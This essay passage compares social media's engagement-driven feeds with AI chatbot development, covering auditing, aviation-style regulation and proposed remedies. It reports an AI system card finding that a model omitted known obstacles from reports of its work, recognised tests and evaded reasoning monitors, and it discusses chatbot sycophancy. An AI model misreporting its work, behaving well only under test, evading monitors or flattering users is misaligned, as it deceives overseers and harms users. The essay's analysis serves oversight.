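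OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and its summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That resembles one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The summary compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on the shelved version. It does suggest that OpenAI had not fully solved the problem of honest reporting when it released the new model. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this itself.

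### What counts against AI developers

A chatbot is harder for outsiders to audit than a feed. Both are personalized, but a feed consists largely of posts that other people have also seen, and researchers have collected thousands of these posts with browser extensions. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user. Auditors can ask volunteers for their conversations or have simulated users talk to the chatbot, but either method may miss a rare fault.

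If testers find no fault in $n$ independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on the fault's true rate is about $3/n$, so after 1,000 clean conversations the rate could still be 0.3%. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in late 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a 0.3% rate would mean 2.4 million faulty conversations a week. OpenAI could search its own logs for these cases, so its staff will usually know more about them than any auditor.

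Users may also want to keep the fault, as many did with GPT-4o. Most Facebook users had no chance to defend the MSI formula because they didn't know what it was.

Competition among AI companies may be stronger than it was among social networks around 2018. When OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic had just insisted that its safeguards were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the disagreement could put the two on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman endorsed the idea, which helps only if both companies act on it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 a few days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut and advertised a higher score than Anthropic's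 best Fable model on a test of professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The most important difference is that a capable AI system might behave well because it recognizes a test. A feed ranker scores posts the same way during an A/B test as after launch. The GPT-6.2 card reports more signs than in GPT-6 that the model recognized it was being tested, which is called "evaluation awareness". In some tests, GPT-6.2 was also better at evading software that monitors a model's written reasoning.

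An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose one in ten new versions has a serious fault. A test catches 90% of the faulty versions and never fails a sound one, so a version that passes has only about a 1% chance of being faulty. Now suppose that faulty versions recognize the test 80% of the time and then behave well. The test catches only 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of them, and the chance that a version is faulty after passing is

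$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.82}{0.1 \times 0.82 + 0.9} \approx 0.084$$

Passing the test lowers the risk only from 10% to 8.4%. A model that recognizes a test may not change its behaviour because of it, so the effect in real systems may be much smaller.

Some faults that disappear in tests may be visible only in use, which in one respect strengthens the case for learning from deployment. A developer could release a model to a small group and watch closely. But a model that can recognize a test may also recognize monitoring, and by the time a serious fault appears in use, the stakes may no longer be low.

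### One industry is a narrow basis

The social media record shows that a company can have evidence of a fault and a workable remedy and still wait more than a year to act. There is therefore no guarantee that AI developers will correct the faults they find. The record isn't enough to predict how often they will fail to, because it contains more failures than quiet repairs and its two main cases aren't independent. Facebook and YouTube both sold attention to many of the same advertisers.

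In commercial aviation, by contrast, US federal regulations require manufacturers to report certain failures and defects to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same type, it issues an airworthiness directive, and airlines may not fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and publishes its findings, is separate from the FAA, so it has no earlier design approval to defend.

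Even aviation regulators may correct a problem only partially at first. A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that changed only the instructions to pilots. That December the agency estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, brought the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later and kept it grounded for 20 months.

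The FAA's first response looks rather like Facebook's, since the agency had an estimate of the harm and chose a milder measure. But after the second crash, regulators could remove the aircraft from service whatever it cost Boeing, whereas Zuckerberg could keep insisting for as long as he liked that changes not materially reduce MSI.

Aviation is only a partial model for AI. A plane crash is visible and everyone agrees it is a disaster, while flattery from an AI system harms people gradually and many of them enjoy it. An aviation-style rule would suit accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, better than it would suit sycophancy.

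OpenAI cites aerospace as a precedent for its layered safeguards, in which an accident happens only if several defences all fail. These include safety training, monitoring, information security and tests by outsiders. None of them gives an outside authority the power to withdraw an AI model, the part of aviation safety that social media most clearly lacked.

### The lessons people draw

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, thinks the main mistake with social media was the failure to regulate it. *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) identifies five features that made social media harmful and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. Sanders and Schneier repeated the comparison in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025), as chatbots were becoming much more widely used. In a 2026 post, Schneier calls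 sycophancy a corporate design decision and says the technology does not make it inevitable.

Developers do have a choice about flattery, because people rewarded agreement much less in some collections of preference data than in others. But calling the result a decision suggests that somebody wanted it, and by OpenAI's account nobody intended the flattery in its April 2025 update. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' doubts.

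*To move forward with AI* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023) reports that members of both parties at a US Senate hearing on AI in May 2023 agreed that Congress should not repeat its mistakes with social media. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who campaigns for limits on advanced systems, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that social media companies had broken their early promises of freedom and democracy and then spent heavily on lobbying. His testimony (openparliament.ca) describes how a company can gain the power to resist correction as it grows. If AI developers do the same, a government that waits for clear evidence of harm may find rules harder to pass.

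Recommenders are a familiar example among people who work on alignment of a system that pursues the wrong goal. Computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system rewarded for clicks can gain by changing users' preferences so that the users become more predictable, as well as by finding what they already like. There is good evidence that the proxy drifts from its purpose, but much less that recommenders change preferences, and the experiment with YouTube bots did not support that claim.

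Altman has called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". The newsletter jasmi.news quotes him, and its author says that the failure to design feeds people are happy with makes her more pessimistic about aligning AI. Her inference is reasonable if commercial pressure caused that failure, because many AI companies face similar pressure. It is weaker if feeds failed because platforms had only crude information about what people valued.

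Every's *AI can fix social media's original sin* is more hopeful. It says platforms treated clicks as evidence of what people really wanted, even though people often click on things that leave them feeling ashamed, and argues that AI offers a way out. The X experiment in which a language model identified hostile posts supports this, since the model could judge what a post expressed without waiting to see who clicked. But a platform still has to want to use the better measure. OpenAI knew the precedent well and still entered the short-video market in September 2025 with Sora, a social app for AI-generated video. At launch, it said it was worried about doomscrolling and addiction (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*).

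### What the proposed remedies would have changed at Facebook

A release-blocking test would have been most useful before Facebook adopted MSI. An employee had already asked whether the planned weight on emoji reactions would promote controversial posts, and a blocking test would have required an answer. An A/B test could have measured the share of toxic or false posts in people's feeds within days, because a new formula immediately changes what they see. Facebook might then have learned before the launch some of what its data scientists confirmed in 2019.

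Like any short A/B test, it would have missed the later responses of publishers and political parties. It also wouldn't have covered features already in use, such as downstream MSI in 2020, unless the company had to retest them regularly. Managers would have needed to set the limit in advance. Otherwise they could have weighed a small rise in toxic posts against a large rise in comments and launched anyway.

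Outside auditors would mainly have shortened the time between a company detecting a problem and the public learning of it. The November 2018 memo on outrage became public in September 2021, 34 months later. An auditor who read internal research and published a report every year could have cut that to about a year, and legislators and advertisers would then have had the evidence well before the 2020 election.

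Publication matters here because Zuckerberg already had the proposal and the test results in April 2020. A private report would have told him little he didn't know, but a public one would have made the proposal harder to refuse. An auditor like the one in Meta's 2026 settlement, whose reports are apparently confidential, might therefore not have changed his decision.

Separating growth metrics from ranking would have affected the April 2020 decision most directly. If Facebook had stopped using MSI to judge launches, Zuckerberg's objection would no longer have applied. The company would probably have lost little, since optimizing for MSI was no longer raising sessions. Managers could still have rejected the change if it reduced sessions, as they did with the first version of the "bad for the world" model.

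Facebook could not have removed engagement from its ranking entirely without building a very different feed. A chatbot developer has more freedom, because it can train on expert ratings and on questions with checkable answers, and use thumbs-up data only to look for problems. But it would also have to avoid using usage data to choose which version to launch. Suppose a team builds ten versions that vary at random and launches the one with the most return visits. On average, the winner will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in return visits. If return visits correlate with flattery at 0.3, the winner will also be about 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations more flattering than average.

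OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If a developer chose five updates in a row this way, each building on the last and with the same spread among the candidates, flattery would rise by about 2.3 standard deviations, even if no user ratings were used in training.
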